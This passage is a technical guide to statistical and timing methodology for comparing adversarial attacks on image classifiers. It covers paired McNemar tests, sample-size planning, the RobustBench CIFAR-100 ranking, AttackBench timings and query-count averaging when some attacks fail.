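This is an average over images, so the evaluator can compare two attacks image by image. The result still depends on E, and a single area doesn't show where the curves cross. The evaluator should therefore show the curves but choose one ε in advance for the main test. Otherwise, an evaluator who is proposing a new attack could pick the ε where it has the largest lead.

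### Testing the difference on the same images

Suppose attacks A and B face the same task on the same 1,000 images, and A succeeds on 520 of them and B on 500. Each image falls into one of four groups. Two very different divisions are compatible with these totals:

| | Attacks that mostly agree | Attacks that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 490 | 310 |
| Only A succeeds | 30 | 210 |
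| Only B succeeds | 10 | 190 |
| Both fail | 470 | 290 |
| Difference | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.8 to 3.2 | −1.9 to 5.9 |
| Exact McNemar test | p ≈ 0.002 | p ≈ 0.34 |

The standard error comes from the outcomes for single images. Let Dᵢ be 1 if only A succeeds on image i, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average of the Dᵢ is the difference δ between the success rates. Let b be the number of images on which only A succeeds and c the number on which only B does. These b + c images are the discordant images, and d = (b + c)/n is their share. Since Dᵢ² is 1 for every discordant image and 0 for the rest, its average is d. The variance of Dᵢ is therefore d − δ², which gives

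$$\hat\delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{d-\hat\delta^2}{n}}$$

Images on which both attacks succeed or both fail add nothing to the difference or to b + c. Both attacks fail on hard images and succeed on easy ones, so pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty that makes a single attack's score uncertain.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant images. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot-control models, explains that if two systems are equally good, each discordant trial is equally likely to favour either. In the left column, A wins 30 of 40 discordant images. The chance that 40 fair coin flips split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10 is 0.2%, which is the p-value. In the right column, a split at least as uneven as 210 to 190 would happen about a third of the time.

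The separate 95% intervals are the same in both columns, 48.9% to 55.1% for A and 46.9% to 53.1% for B, so they can't distinguish these cases. Because the intervals overlap, a reader might call both differences unresolved, although A's lead in the left column is clear. A test for independent samples has the same problem. Its standard error is 2.2 points in both columns, which is 3.5 times too large for attacks that mostly agree. The evaluator would need more than 12 times as many images to compensate.

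*SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that operate computers, avoids this mistake. It gives an interval for each success rate but tests the differences separately, using the exact McNemar test on the same 50 cases. An attack may try a case several times, but each case counts once, as a success if any allowed attempt works.

With 50 images, the test can detect only large differences. Even if every discordant image favours the same attack, it takes six of them to get a p-value below 0.05 (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031). Six images out of 50 is a difference of 12 percentage points in success rate. The minimum of six applies to samples of any size, so a lead of five images can never be significant under this test.

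*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) uses McNemar's test to compare two measures computed on the same adversarial examples, but tests differences between the attacks' success rates as if the samples were independent. If the attacks started from the same records, pairing their results by record would usually have made real differences easier to detect.

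Some evaluations have more than one outcome per image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues attacked 200 images towards each of nine wrong labels, for 1,800 attacks per method and dataset. These results are not independent, because each image contributes nine of them. As with repeated runs, the evaluator should first average the outcomes for each image, separately for each method, and then use the 200 differences between the two methods' averages. The areas under success curves also give one such difference per image.

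In a comparison between an ensemble such as AutoAttack and one of its own members, the useful results are how many more images the ensemble breaks and how much more computation it takes. Testing whether the ensemble beats the member makes no sense, because the member can't break an image that the ensemble misses.

A paper should publish all four counts or, better, the outcome for every image. Readers can't carry out the test with only the two success rates. In the example above, those rates are consistent with any discordant share from 2% to 98%.

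### How many images a comparison needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If δ is small, the standard error is close to √(d/n), and solving for n gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

For comparison, the last column of this table shows how many images each attack would need if the evaluator drew a separate sample for each attack and both success rates were near 50%.

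| True difference | d = 4% | d = 10% | d = 40% | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,100 | 7,800 | 31,400 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 780 | 2,000 | 7,800 | 9,800 |
| 5 points | not possible | 310 | 1,250 | 1,570 |

One cell has no number because two attacks can't differ by 5 points if they disagree on only 4% of images. The exact test is slightly stricter than the approximation behind the formula, so it makes sense to add about a tenth to the number of images when the attacks are expected to disagree on only a few.

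Pairing reduces the number of images needed more when the two attacks agree more often. At d = 4%, a paired comparison needs less than a tenth as many images as separate samples would, and at d = 40% it needs four-fifths as many. To estimate d, an evaluator can run both attacks on 100 or 200 tuning images and count the disagreements. The success rates also set an upper limit on d. If the attacks succeed on 98% and 96% of images, they fail on 2% and 4%, so they can disagree on at most 6%.

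A sample of 512 images is therefore enough to detect a two-point difference only if the attacks disagree on no more than about 2.6% of images. Two versions of the same gradient attack may well disagree that rarely. A gradient attack and a query-based attack are unlikely to do so on a model that masks its gradients, but their success rates may then differ so much that far fewer images are enough.

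### First and second place on RobustBench

The same calculation works for two models attacked on the same images. In a 3 April 2026 copy of the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100, the top model has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and the second has 42.25%. The gap of 0.41 percentage points equals 41 of the 10,000 test images.

The second model is a modified version of the first. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) made it in *MeanSparse* by adding an operation before each activation function in the leading network. When an internal value is close to its average over the training images, the operation replaces it with that average. They reported that this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

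The operation's output is constant around the average, so its gradient there is zero and a gradient attack gets no information about how to change those values. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients, but argue that query-based and adaptive attacks still show an improvement. According to RobustBench, the lower figure of 42.25% comes from AutoAttack's gradient method combined with BPDA, which replaces an unusable derivative with an approximation. The stronger attack broke another 253 images, and the modified model went from 2.11 points above the original to 0.41 points below it.

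A significance test would not have prevented the original claim. Amini and colleagues consider significance settled because AutoAttack's results hardly vary between runs, but this does not measure the variation between images. Their lead would have passed a test for that as well. Two models with robust accuracies of 42.67% and 44.78% can disagree on at most 87.45% of images, or 8,745 images, so the lead of 211 images was at least 211/√8,745, or about 2.3, standard errors, however much the two models agreed. The lead disappeared because the attack had been too weak.

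The first model currently withstands its strongest known attack on 41 more images than the second. Both results cover all 10,000 test images, so the gap on those images involves no sampling error. For new images of the same kind, the gap is significant only if the two models disagree on no more than about 415 test images, or roughly 4% of the test set. The ranking gives only totals, so a reader can't check this. The two networks share almost all their weights, which should keep disagreements rare, but they were tested against different attacks, which probably adds some. If they do disagree on 4%, detecting a true difference of 0.41 percentage points with 80% power would take about 18,700 images, nearly twice the size of the test set.

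The ranking has 38 entries, and 31 of the 37 gaps between neighbours are below one point, so small differences in the task can also affect the order. Three entries are noted as using a budget of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. One of them falls from 62.55% ordinary accuracy to 30.20% robust accuracy, an average of about 4 points for each 1/255. If the decline is even, the smaller budget adds about 0.4 points to its robust accuracy, as much as the gap between first and second place.

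The scores also come from different attacks. The first model's 42.66% comes from an attack called MALT, and the third model's 41.80% comes from its designers' own evaluation. Using the strongest known attack on each model is the right way to judge its robustness, but a model that few people have tried to break may rank too high, and its rank can drop if someone finds a stronger attack.

### Many comparisons

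A test at the 5% level finds a difference between two equally strong attacks up to 5% of the time. If a new attack is no better than any of nine other attacks, and the nine tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Tests on shared images are not independent, so the chance is usually smaller but still well above 5%.

*SIR* makes nine comparisons and adjusts for them with Holm's method. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With k comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and the evaluator stops at the first that fails. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. For nine comparisons, the first threshold is 0.0056. To pass it with *SIR*'s 50 cases, an attack would need to win at least nine discordant cases and lose none, a lead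 of at least 18 percentage points.

The lead of 30 to 10 in the earlier example has a p-value of 0.0022 and would pass this threshold. It might not pass if the paper compared all pairs among ten attacks, because the 45 comparisons would lower the first threshold to 0.0011. A paper about one new attack can avoid this by comparing only that attack with each of the other nine. The evaluator should plan for the stricter threshold when choosing the sample size. With nine comparisons, the factor 7.84 in the formula rises to about 13, so a two-point difference at d = 4% requires about 1,300 images instead of 780.

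Holm's method may be too strict when searching through many attacks or classes. *Models of Computational Profiles* (2021) compared attacked and ordinary images separately for ten classes and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings rather than the chance of any false finding. This procedure is suitable for choosing which differences to study further, but less suitable for a paper's main claim.

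A paper can claim that its new attack beats every rival without correcting for multiple comparisons. That claim requires the attack to pass all nine tests at the 5% level. If the attack is no better than one of the rivals, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all nine. Correction is necessary when a paper picks out the comparisons that turned out well.

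### Repeated use of one test set

These corrections cover only the comparisons a paper reports. Researchers also try variants they never publish, and they have used the same CIFAR test images for many years. A researcher who keeps the variant with the best score is partly selecting for luck on those images.

Within a single paper, the effect can be small. Amini and colleagues report CIFAR-10 test results for eight settings of their method. For one network, robust accuracy under a single gradient attack rises from 73.87% without the operation to 74.74% at the best setting. If all eight settings were equally good and their results had a correlation of 0.95, choosing the best would add only about 0.14 points on average, so luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the 0.87-point gain. They found a similar pattern on the training images, which supports this conclusion.

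The effect can be larger across a whole field. Suppose researchers test 100 equally robust models on the CIFAR-100 test set, each with a true robust accuracy near 42%, and the models' results have a correlation of 0.8. The best score would then exceed the true value by about 0.55 percentage points on average, which is more than the gap between the top two models on RobustBench. The number of models and the correlation are assumptions, and nobody knows how many unpublished variants researchers tried for the models in a ranking. The calculation also assumes that researchers choose all the variants in advance. In practice, they design new ones after seeing earlier scores, which can fit the methods even more closely to the test images.

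New images are the best protection, but newly collected ones can differ in kind from the originals, as the million-image evaluation showed. Many attack papers use only about 1,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so an evaluator can more simply check a published lead by drawing a new random sample from the rest and running both attacks on it with the published settings.

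## Timing attacks fairly

Papers that introduce an attack often claim that it is faster than older attacks. They measure speed in seconds, iterations or model calls, and which of two attacks is faster can depend on the unit. Running time also depends on the library, the batch size and the attacked model, so a speed-up measured in one setting may disappear in another.

### What each unit of cost hides

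| Unit | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Iterations | The number of model calls in each iteration |
| Forward passes | All computation of gradients |
| Backward passes | Calls that only check the model's output, including every call of a query-based attack |
| Forward plus backward passes | Work outside the model, and how well the code uses the hardware |
| Seconds | The causes of a difference: hardware, number precision, batch size, library or other jobs on the machine |

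One step of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass, but other attacks need more. The attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) is an extreme case. It uses the fact that many networks are linear within small regions of the space of images, and searches one region after another for the nearest adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 it checks up to 400 regions from each of three starting points, or 1,200 iterations per image. Each iteration can take 500 steps of an optimisation routine, for a total of up to 600,000 steps per image, and each step needs several passes through the network.

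Counting an attack's passes through the model lets readers compare attacks run on different machines. However, this method treats every pass as taking the same time and leaves out any computation outside the model.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of about 20 white-box attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the original authors' code. They ran all 102 against CIFAR-10 models on the full test set, and a selection against ImageNet models on 5,000 random images. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

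A wrapper around the model counts the passes for each image and saves the best adversarial example found, even if the attack later returns a worse one. Once an image reaches the limit on passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress.

To compare fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, Cinà and colleagues turned every fixed-budget attack into a search for the smallest successful ε. The search runs the attack ten times per image. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has an upper and a lower limit, then narrows the gap by binary search. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 gradient steps.

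The optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest known changes. Let rᵢ be the distance that the attack needs on image i, and let rᵢ* be the smallest distance that any tested attack found. Let ε₀ be the largest of the rᵢ*. Over the images that the model labels correctly before the attack, the score is equivalent to

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_i \max(0,\;\varepsilon_0 - r_i)}{\sum_i (\varepsilon_0 - r_i^*)}$$

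An attack's score on each model is the ratio of two areas under success curves. The score is 100% if the attack matches the best known distance on every image and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀. The global score, which determines the ranking, is the average of these scores over the models.

The hardest image sets ε₀, which affects every score. Suppose the best known distance is 0.4 on nearly every image and an attack needs 0.6. With ε₀ = 2 it scores 87.5%, but if one unusually hard image raises ε₀ to 10, the score rises to 97.9%. A small difference in optimality can therefore correspond to a large difference in distance. The score also does not measure computation, so the ranking does not show which attack is faster.

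### DDN and APGD

DDN and APGD tie for first place on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm. DDN is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the size of the perturbation separately from its direction. APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, sets its own step size.

| | DDN | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Forward passes | 998 | 775 |
| Backward passes | 998 | 755 |
| Seconds | 278 | 709 |

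APGD makes 23% fewer calls but takes about two and a half times as long. A paper could call either attack faster.

The single-model results in the appendix explain part of this. The call counts are averages over five models, but the running times match those of the slowest model, an adversarially trained network that Cinà and colleagues label C5. On C5, APGD makes 1,850 calls and DDN makes 1,998, so APGD makes only 7% fewer. The two attacks also tie in optimality only on average. DDN leads by 7.6 points on a model with a certified defence, and APGD leads by 9.6 points on a model that masks its gradients.

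Cinà and colleagues do not state whether the reported times cover the whole test set or a single batch of 128 images, but the times almost certainly cover one batch. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, a wide residual network, DDN makes 2,000 calls per image in 262 seconds. If that covered all 10,000 images, the V100 graphics processor would have handled about 76,000 calls per second. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues timed the same type of network on a newer processor in 2025, and their figures work out to about 2,600 calls per second. A single batch would mean about 1,000 calls per second on the V100, which is plausible. At that rate, the full test set would take about 6 hours with DDN and more than 15 hours with APGD.

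The times also allow a rough price for each kind of pass. DDN makes 999 forward and 999 backward passes on C5 in 278 seconds. FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, makes 360 forward and 1,619 backward passes in 288 seconds. With f and b as the time for one forward and one backward pass on a batch,

$$999f + 999b = 278, \qquad 360f + 1619b = 288$$

which gives f ≈ 0.13 and b ≈ 0.15 seconds. In training, a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, but an attack needs gradients only for the image and not for the network's weights.

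These times per pass predict the running time of VFGA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, but not that of APGD. On C5, VFGA makes 768 forward and 36 backward passes, which should take 105 seconds, and the measured time is 106. APGD's passes should take about 257 seconds, but the measured time is 709. Something other than the number of passes accounts for the remaining time, about 450 seconds.

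### The same attack in different libraries

The results for C5 under the ℓ2 norm suggest that the cause lies in the code:

| Attack | Library | Forward | Backward | Seconds | Optimality on C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | AdvLib | 999 | 999 | 278 | 96.6% |
| DDN | Foolbox | 999 | 999 | 278 | 96.6% |
| APGD | AdvLib | 1,000 | 990 | 277 | 95.7% |
| APGD | Original code | 935 | 915 | 709 | 96.0% |
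| PGD | AdvLib | 999 | 989 | 274 | 29.4% |
| PGD | Foolbox | 1,000 | 990 | 729 | 86.4% |
| PGD | ART | 1,010 | 980 | 765 | 93.3% |
| PGD | TorchAttacks | 1,000 | 990 | 812 | 94.9% |

In AdvLib, APGD is as fast as DDN. The four versions of PGD make almost exactly the same number of calls, but the slowest takes three times as long as the fastest. The fastest also finds much larger changes than the others, so its time alone would be misleading.

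The slow rows are all fixed-budget attacks outside AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues mention that only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own ε. During the search for the smallest ε, the images in a batch soon need different values. Code that accepts only one value per batch probably has to attack the images in smaller groups, which use the GPU less efficiently.

A separate test with a batch size of one supports this explanation. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Foolbox's BIM takes 692 seconds in batches of 128, while PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack in AdvLib, takes 285. With one image at a time, BIM is slightly faster, at 10.2 seconds to PDPGD's 12.4. Much of the time that AttackBench records for fixed-budget attacks therefore comes from its search over ε. An evaluator who tests a single ε doesn't need that search and may find very different times.

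No single multiplier converts one library's running times into another's. The original APGD code takes 1.5 times as long as AdvLib's on the undefended network and 18 times as long on the model with the certified defence. That model runs quickly, so overhead in the attack code makes up more of the total time.

An attack's strength can also depend on which library implements it. Under the ℓ1 norm, APGD has an optimality of 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in ART. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original code uses one, and the extra starts use up the 2,000 passes allowed before the search reaches smaller values of ε. ART's version might do well at a single ε with enough passes. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scores 36.2% under the ℓ2 norm and AdvLib's version scores 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the two use different loss functions.

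The fastest APGD implementation in the appendix doesn't run properly. On C5, the TorchAttacks version makes one forward pass and no backward pass, takes 0.1 seconds, and has a success rate of 7.6%. Those successes are probably images that the model mislabels without any attack. By the definition above, its optimality should be zero, but the appendix lists 70.9%. Anyone who uses these results to choose an attack should check the success rate and the number of forward and backward passes as well as the optimality.

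*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same 102 implementations and nine models without adding new timings. It attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the 2024 appendix gives AdvLib's version an average of about 81%, so the figure belongs to the original code. Researchers can still add new attacks to the ranking through the AttackBench leaderboard, and the benchmark is available as a Python package. They don't need to rerun the old attacks, because optimality depends only on distances, but a new attack's running time is comparable only if they measure it on the same hardware.

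### One perturbation budget or all of them

Whether a fixed-budget or a minimum-norm attack is faster depends on how many values of ε the paper reports. Croce and colleagues timed their attack and three others on 500 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU, using a normally trained network. PGD, a fixed-budget attack, took about 18 hours for one ε with 40 steps and 10,000 random restarts. CW, a minimum-norm attack, took 55 hours for all values of ε. Because PGD must be rerun for each ε, it takes about as long as CW for three values (about 54 hours) and longer for four (about 72 hours).

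Croce and colleagues report five budgets:

| Attack | Time for five budgets | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Under 1 minute | 72.2% | 20.8% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 90 hours | 67.6% | 14.6% |
| CW, 100,000 iterations | 55 hours | 69.4% | 9.2% |
| Their own attack | 150 hours | 69.0% | 9.8% |

PGD takes 90 hours if it attacks every image again at each of the five values of ε. Starting at the smallest ε and carrying only the surviving images forward, as described earlier, would reduce this to about 56 hours, practically the same as CW's 55. This estimate uses the robust accuracies that Croce and colleagues measured and assumes that every attacked image takes the same time.

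Which attack is stronger also depends on ε. PGD breaks nine more images than CW at ε = 0.1, but CW breaks 27 more at ε = 0.4. Neither attack offers a better trade-off between success and running time overall.

Most of these hours lowered robust accuracy very little, which a comparison at a single running time would not have shown. With a single start instead of 10,000, PGD left a robust accuracy of 68.6% at ε = 0.1 and 18.2% at ε = 0.4. The other 9,999 starts lowered these figures by 1.0 and 3.6 points. If the time is proportional to the number of starts, single-start PGD needs about 6.5 seconds per value of ε, or half a minute for all five. It takes a similar time to DeepFool and is stronger at all five values. Similarly, increasing CW's limit from 10,000 iterations to 100,000 broke just one more image at ε = 0.4.

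### Early stopping and slow batches

An attack that stops as soon as it fools the model takes little time on easy images. If a competing attack always runs to its last step, part of the difference in running time comes from its lack of a stopping rule, which the evaluator could add. A minimum-norm attack, however, needs to continue after its first success to look for a smaller change, so it is unfair to compare its full running time with a fixed-budget attack's time to first success.

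With early stopping, call counts can also understate running time. Graphics processors handle images in batches, and many implementations run each batch until its last image is finished. Suppose 99% of images need 40 steps and 1% need 1,000. The average is about 50 steps per image, but a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one slow image, so it runs for about 735 steps on average. A count of 50 steps per image may therefore understate the running time by a factor of nearly 15.

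Removing finished images from the batch saves less time than one would expect from the call count, because a processor working on one or two images is mostly idle. Filling the free places with new images works better. An evaluator who compares two attacks should handle finished images the same way for both, or report that the implementations differ in this respect.

### Large batches can weaken an attack

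Larger batches usually save time but can also change the results. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, attacked four undefended ImageNet models with batch sizes from 1 to 128. They used 10,000 images from a newer test set and averaged five runs. Against InceptionV3, PGD with an ℓ2 limit succeeded on 94.54% of images when it attacked them one at a time and on 85.47% in batches of 128. A nine-point gap on 10,000 images is too large to be explained by sampling error.

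The attack weakened as the batch size grew because standard software averages the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. When Redgrave and Crum summed the losses instead, the attack kept its strength at every batch size. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers also weakened the attacks.

In exact arithmetic, the division shouldn't matter. PGD rescales the gradient to a fixed length under the ℓ2 norm and uses only its signs under the ℓ∞ norm, so a constant factor cancels out. Redgrave and Crum attribute the effect to vanishing gradients, values too small for the computer to handle accurately. To avoid dividing by zero, many implementations also add a small constant before dividing by the gradient's length, and this constant can dominate when the gradient is tiny. That would explain why the effect was larger under the ℓ2 norm.

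A paper shouldn't combine a success rate from small batches with a time from large ones. To check whether batch size affects the success rate, an evaluator can attack the same 100 images one at a time and in one large batch, using the same random starting points. The results should agree on almost every image, and a clear drop in success in the large batch points to a fault. The same check works for 16-bit numbers.

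### Ensembles take longer on robust models

AutoAttack and similar ensembles pass only the surviving images to the next attack. Their running time therefore depends on the model's robustness. If n₀ is the number of images at the start, nⱼ the number that survive the first j attacks, and tⱼ the time that attack j takes per image, the total is

$$T = n_0t_1 + n_1t_2 + n_2t_3 + n_3t_4$$

Suppose an evaluator runs four attacks on 1,000 images, and each takes 10 seconds per image. On a weak model, 50 images survive the first attack. On a robust model, 600 do. If the later attacks break no more images, the totals are

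$$10{,}000 + 3\cdot 50\cdot 10 = 11{,}500 \quad\text{and}\quad 10{,}000 + 3\cdot 600\cdot 10 = 28{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

The same software takes almost two and a half times as long on the robust model. A single attack that needs 20 seconds per image would take 20,000 seconds on either model. It would be slower than the ensemble on the weak model and faster on the robust one, so anyone claiming that it is faster than the ensemble has to name the model.

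Melis and colleagues measured this effect with AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used models with the same wide residual architecture and type of training for both norms. Under the ℓ∞ norm, 678 images survived and the evaluation took 2,449 seconds. Under the ℓ2 norm, both figures were 22% higher, at 828 images and 2,986 seconds.

They also timed each stage. Under the ℓ∞ norm:

| Attacks run so far | Images broken | Calls per image | Seconds |
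|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient attack | 28.6% | 196 | 74 |
| Plus targeted gradient attack | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 |
| Plus FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 |
| Plus Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 |

Here, the last two attacks used 77% of the time without breaking another image. Melis and colleagues conclude that they are not worth the time for models without masked gradients. But on a fourth model, which masks its gradients, Square Attack raised the share of broken images from 75.6% to 86.5%. An evaluator can't know beforehand whether Square Attack will break more images, so dropping it to save time could overstate a new defence's robustness by more than ten points. A faster option is to run the last two attacks on a random sample of the unbroken images and use the estimator for fast and slow attacks described earlier.

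### Work left off the clock

Some attacks do much of their computation before processing the first test image. A transfer attack, for example, may need a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. If training takes 10 hours and the attack then takes 1 second per image, the total time averages 37 seconds per image for a test of 1,000 images and 1.04 seconds for a test of a million. Reporting only the 1 second is reasonable if the surrogate already exists and everyone can download it. Otherwise, the paper should give the set-up time and the time per image separately, so that readers can calculate the total for their own number of images.

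Tuning an attack can take longer than running it. Trying 20 settings on 100 images each requires 2,000 attack runs, twice as many as a final test on 1,000 images. AttackBench avoids most tuning by using each implementation's default settings, but this favours attacks whose defaults suit a limit of 2,000 calls. Researchers who tune attacks for speed should report the tuning time for each attack.

Other errors come from starting or stopping the clock at the wrong moment. A graphics processor works in the background, so the program can move on to its next line before the computation is finished. A clock stopped then may measure little more than the time taken to send the instructions. The program has to wait for the processor to finish before each clock reading. This is called synchronisation, and the PyTorch command for it is `torch.cuda.synchronize()`. The first batch also takes longer because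 the software is still loading code, reserving memory and sometimes testing which method is fastest for each layer. In a short test, this warm-up can take longer than the attack itself, and it is added only to the time of whichever attack runs first.

### A timing protocol

An evaluator who wants to claim that attack A is faster than attack B can use the following procedure, once both attacks face the same model and the same task:

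1. **Fix the machine.** Use the same processor, software versions and number precision for both attacks, with no other jobs running. A shared computing cluster is good enough for call counts but not for small differences in time.
2. **Check the implementations.** Use the original code or a library that reproduces its published results, and confirm that the attack makes the expected number of calls. If possible, run both attacks in the same library.
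3. **Tune the batch size for each attack.** On separate tuning images, find the batch size with the shortest time per image that does not lower the success rate. Forcing the same batch size on both attacks penalises the one that needs less memory.
4. **Warm up and synchronise.** Run one batch without recording it, then synchronise before starting and before stopping the clock.
5. **Use the same images and alternate the attacks.** Run A, then B, then A again, so that a processor that slows down as it heats up affects both. Five repetitions are usually enough to show how much the times vary.
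6. **Record calls for every image.** Count forward and backward passes separately, and note the call at which the attack first succeeds.
7. **Report set-up separately.** This includes tuning, surrogate training and any search over ε. For an ensemble, give the time and the number of survivors after each stage.

The spread between repetitions measures only how steadily the machine runs. A different sample of images could still change which attack is faster, especially if the attacks stop early. Call counts are better for estimating this uncertainty because there is one for each image, while running time is usually recorded only for whole batches. With batches of 128, 512 images give four timings. The standard error is calculated from the image-by-image differences between A's and B's calls, as in the paired comparison of success rates. Images on which an attack fails need separate treatment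 because their call counts depend on the limit the evaluator chose.

If calls and seconds favor different attacks, the paper should report both and try to explain why. When an attack makes fewer calls but takes more seconds, as with APGD, this suggests slow code or inefficient batches, which a programmer may be able to fix. If A makes fewer calls and also takes less time, the claim that it is faster is much better supported.

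The main result should be a graph of success rate against the number of calls, with a second version for seconds. If the attack takes the same steps whatever its limit, a single run gives the whole curve, because the evaluator can count how many images the attack had broken after each call. Many strong attacks instead set their step sizes according to the total number of steps, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step APGD run differ from a complete 100-step run. For these attacks, the evaluator needs a separate run for each limit, for example 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps. The four shorter runs together take only 44% as many steps as the longest.

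If the curves cross, the paper should state where, for example, "A breaks more images below 200 calls, and B breaks more above that." Readers then know which attack to use for a quick check and which for a final evaluation.

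## Averaging query counts and times when some attacks fail

An attack that fails on hard images can appear to need fewer queries than one that succeeds on them. Most papers on query-based attacks report the mean number of queries over successful attacks only, which leaves out the images on which the attack fails. If those are mostly hard images, the mean mainly describes the easier ones.

Suppose attacks A and B are run on the same 100 images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Both break the same 60 images at 200 queries each. A fails on the other 40, while B breaks them at 4,000 queries each. B does at least as well as A on every image, but its mean over successes is 1,720 queries and A's is 200.

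A's 40 failures are censored runs, meaning that they stopped at the limit without success. They show that A needs more than 10,000 queries on those images, but not how many more, or whether any number would be enough. Every summary of A's cost has to deal with them somehow:

| Summary | A | B | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 200 | 1,720 | The failed images would have cost as much as the broken ones |
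| Mean with failures counted at the limit | 4,120 | 1,720 | The attacker gives up after 10,000 queries |
| Total queries per success | 6,867 | 1,720 | A new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last one |
| Median over all images | 200 | 200 | The harder half of the images doesn't matter |

Counting each failure as using the full query limit gives exactly the mean number of queries that an attacker with that limit uses per image. This mean underestimates what A would need without a limit. It also changes with the limit, so it is meaningless unless the paper states the limit. With a limit of 100,000 queries, A's mean rises to 40,120 and B's stays at 1,720. With a limit of 3,000, B also fails on the 40 hard images, and both means are 1,320.

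The median can be computed without guessing values for the failed runs as long as the attack breaks more than half of the images, but here it doesn't reflect the hard images at all. A higher percentile does. The 90th percentile is 4,000 queries for B and more than 10,000 for A.

Readers can often convert one mean into another. With s as the success rate, m as the mean over successes and L as the limit,

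$$\text{mean with failures at the limit} = s\,m + (1-s)L, \qquad \text{queries per success} = m + \frac{1-s}{s}\,L$$

Both formulas require that every failed run used its full limit. They work equally well for model calls or seconds.

### Expected running time and restarts

Total queries per success is a measure from optimisation research. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe a benchmark for programs that search for a function's minimum using only the function's values, much as a query-based attacker uses only a model's output. They call the measure average runtime and trace it to work by K. Price in 1997. It is also still known by an earlier name, expected running time (ERT).

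The measure describes an imaginary algorithm that starts again after every failure until it succeeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, there are on average (1 − p)/p failed runs before the first success. The expected running time is therefore

$$E(T) = E(T_{\text{success}}) + \frac{1-p}{p}\,E(T_{\text{failure}})$$

For attack A this gives 200 + (0.4/0.6) × 10,000, or 6,867 queries.

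The formula requires a success probability above zero. COCO also pools runs on about 15 versions of each test function, and Hansen and colleagues assume that running time has the same distribution on all of them. This assumption is plausible for COCO because the versions are mostly shifted or rotated copies of one function, but *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis* (2017) calls the pooling "very questionable" and recommends at least five to ten runs on each version.

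Images differ from one another far more than rotated copies of a function do. Attack A's results could come from 100 images that each break in 60% of runs, or from 60 that always break and 40 that never do. The expected running time is calculated as 6,867 in both cases, but in the second case the true value for each of the 40 images is infinite, because restarting the attack never breaks them. Restarts also don't help a deterministic attack, since it would fail on the same image every time.

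An evaluator can check the restart assumption by running the attack again on the failed images with new seeds. If every image had a 60% chance of breaking in each run, about 24 of the 40 failed images would break in the second run. If none do, the assumption is wrong.

Published results suggest that failures often depend on the image. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with three variants of one attack on 50 images. The variants failed on 22, 21 and 21 images, nearly the same ones each time. They succeeded on most of the others in fewer than 100 iterations, and only 9 or 10 images took longer.

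Queries per success is meaningful for an attacker who needs adversarial examples but doesn't care which images they come from. Such an attacker can move on to a new random image after each failure, so p is the share of images that the attack breaks. But that attacker would also give up sooner. With a limit of 200 queries, A and B each use 20,000 queries on 100 images and break 60, which is 333 queries per success. Hansen and colleagues similarly warn that the result can depend heavily on when the algorithm stops.

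If an attack breaks no images, its expected running time is undefined. *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025), a study of optimisation programs, replaces undefined running times with a penalty of 10 million evaluations multiplied by the number of variables. An average over such penalties depends more on the penalty than on the algorithm. For an attack, it is better to report zero successes and the upper confidence limit on the success rate.

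### The curve of success against queries

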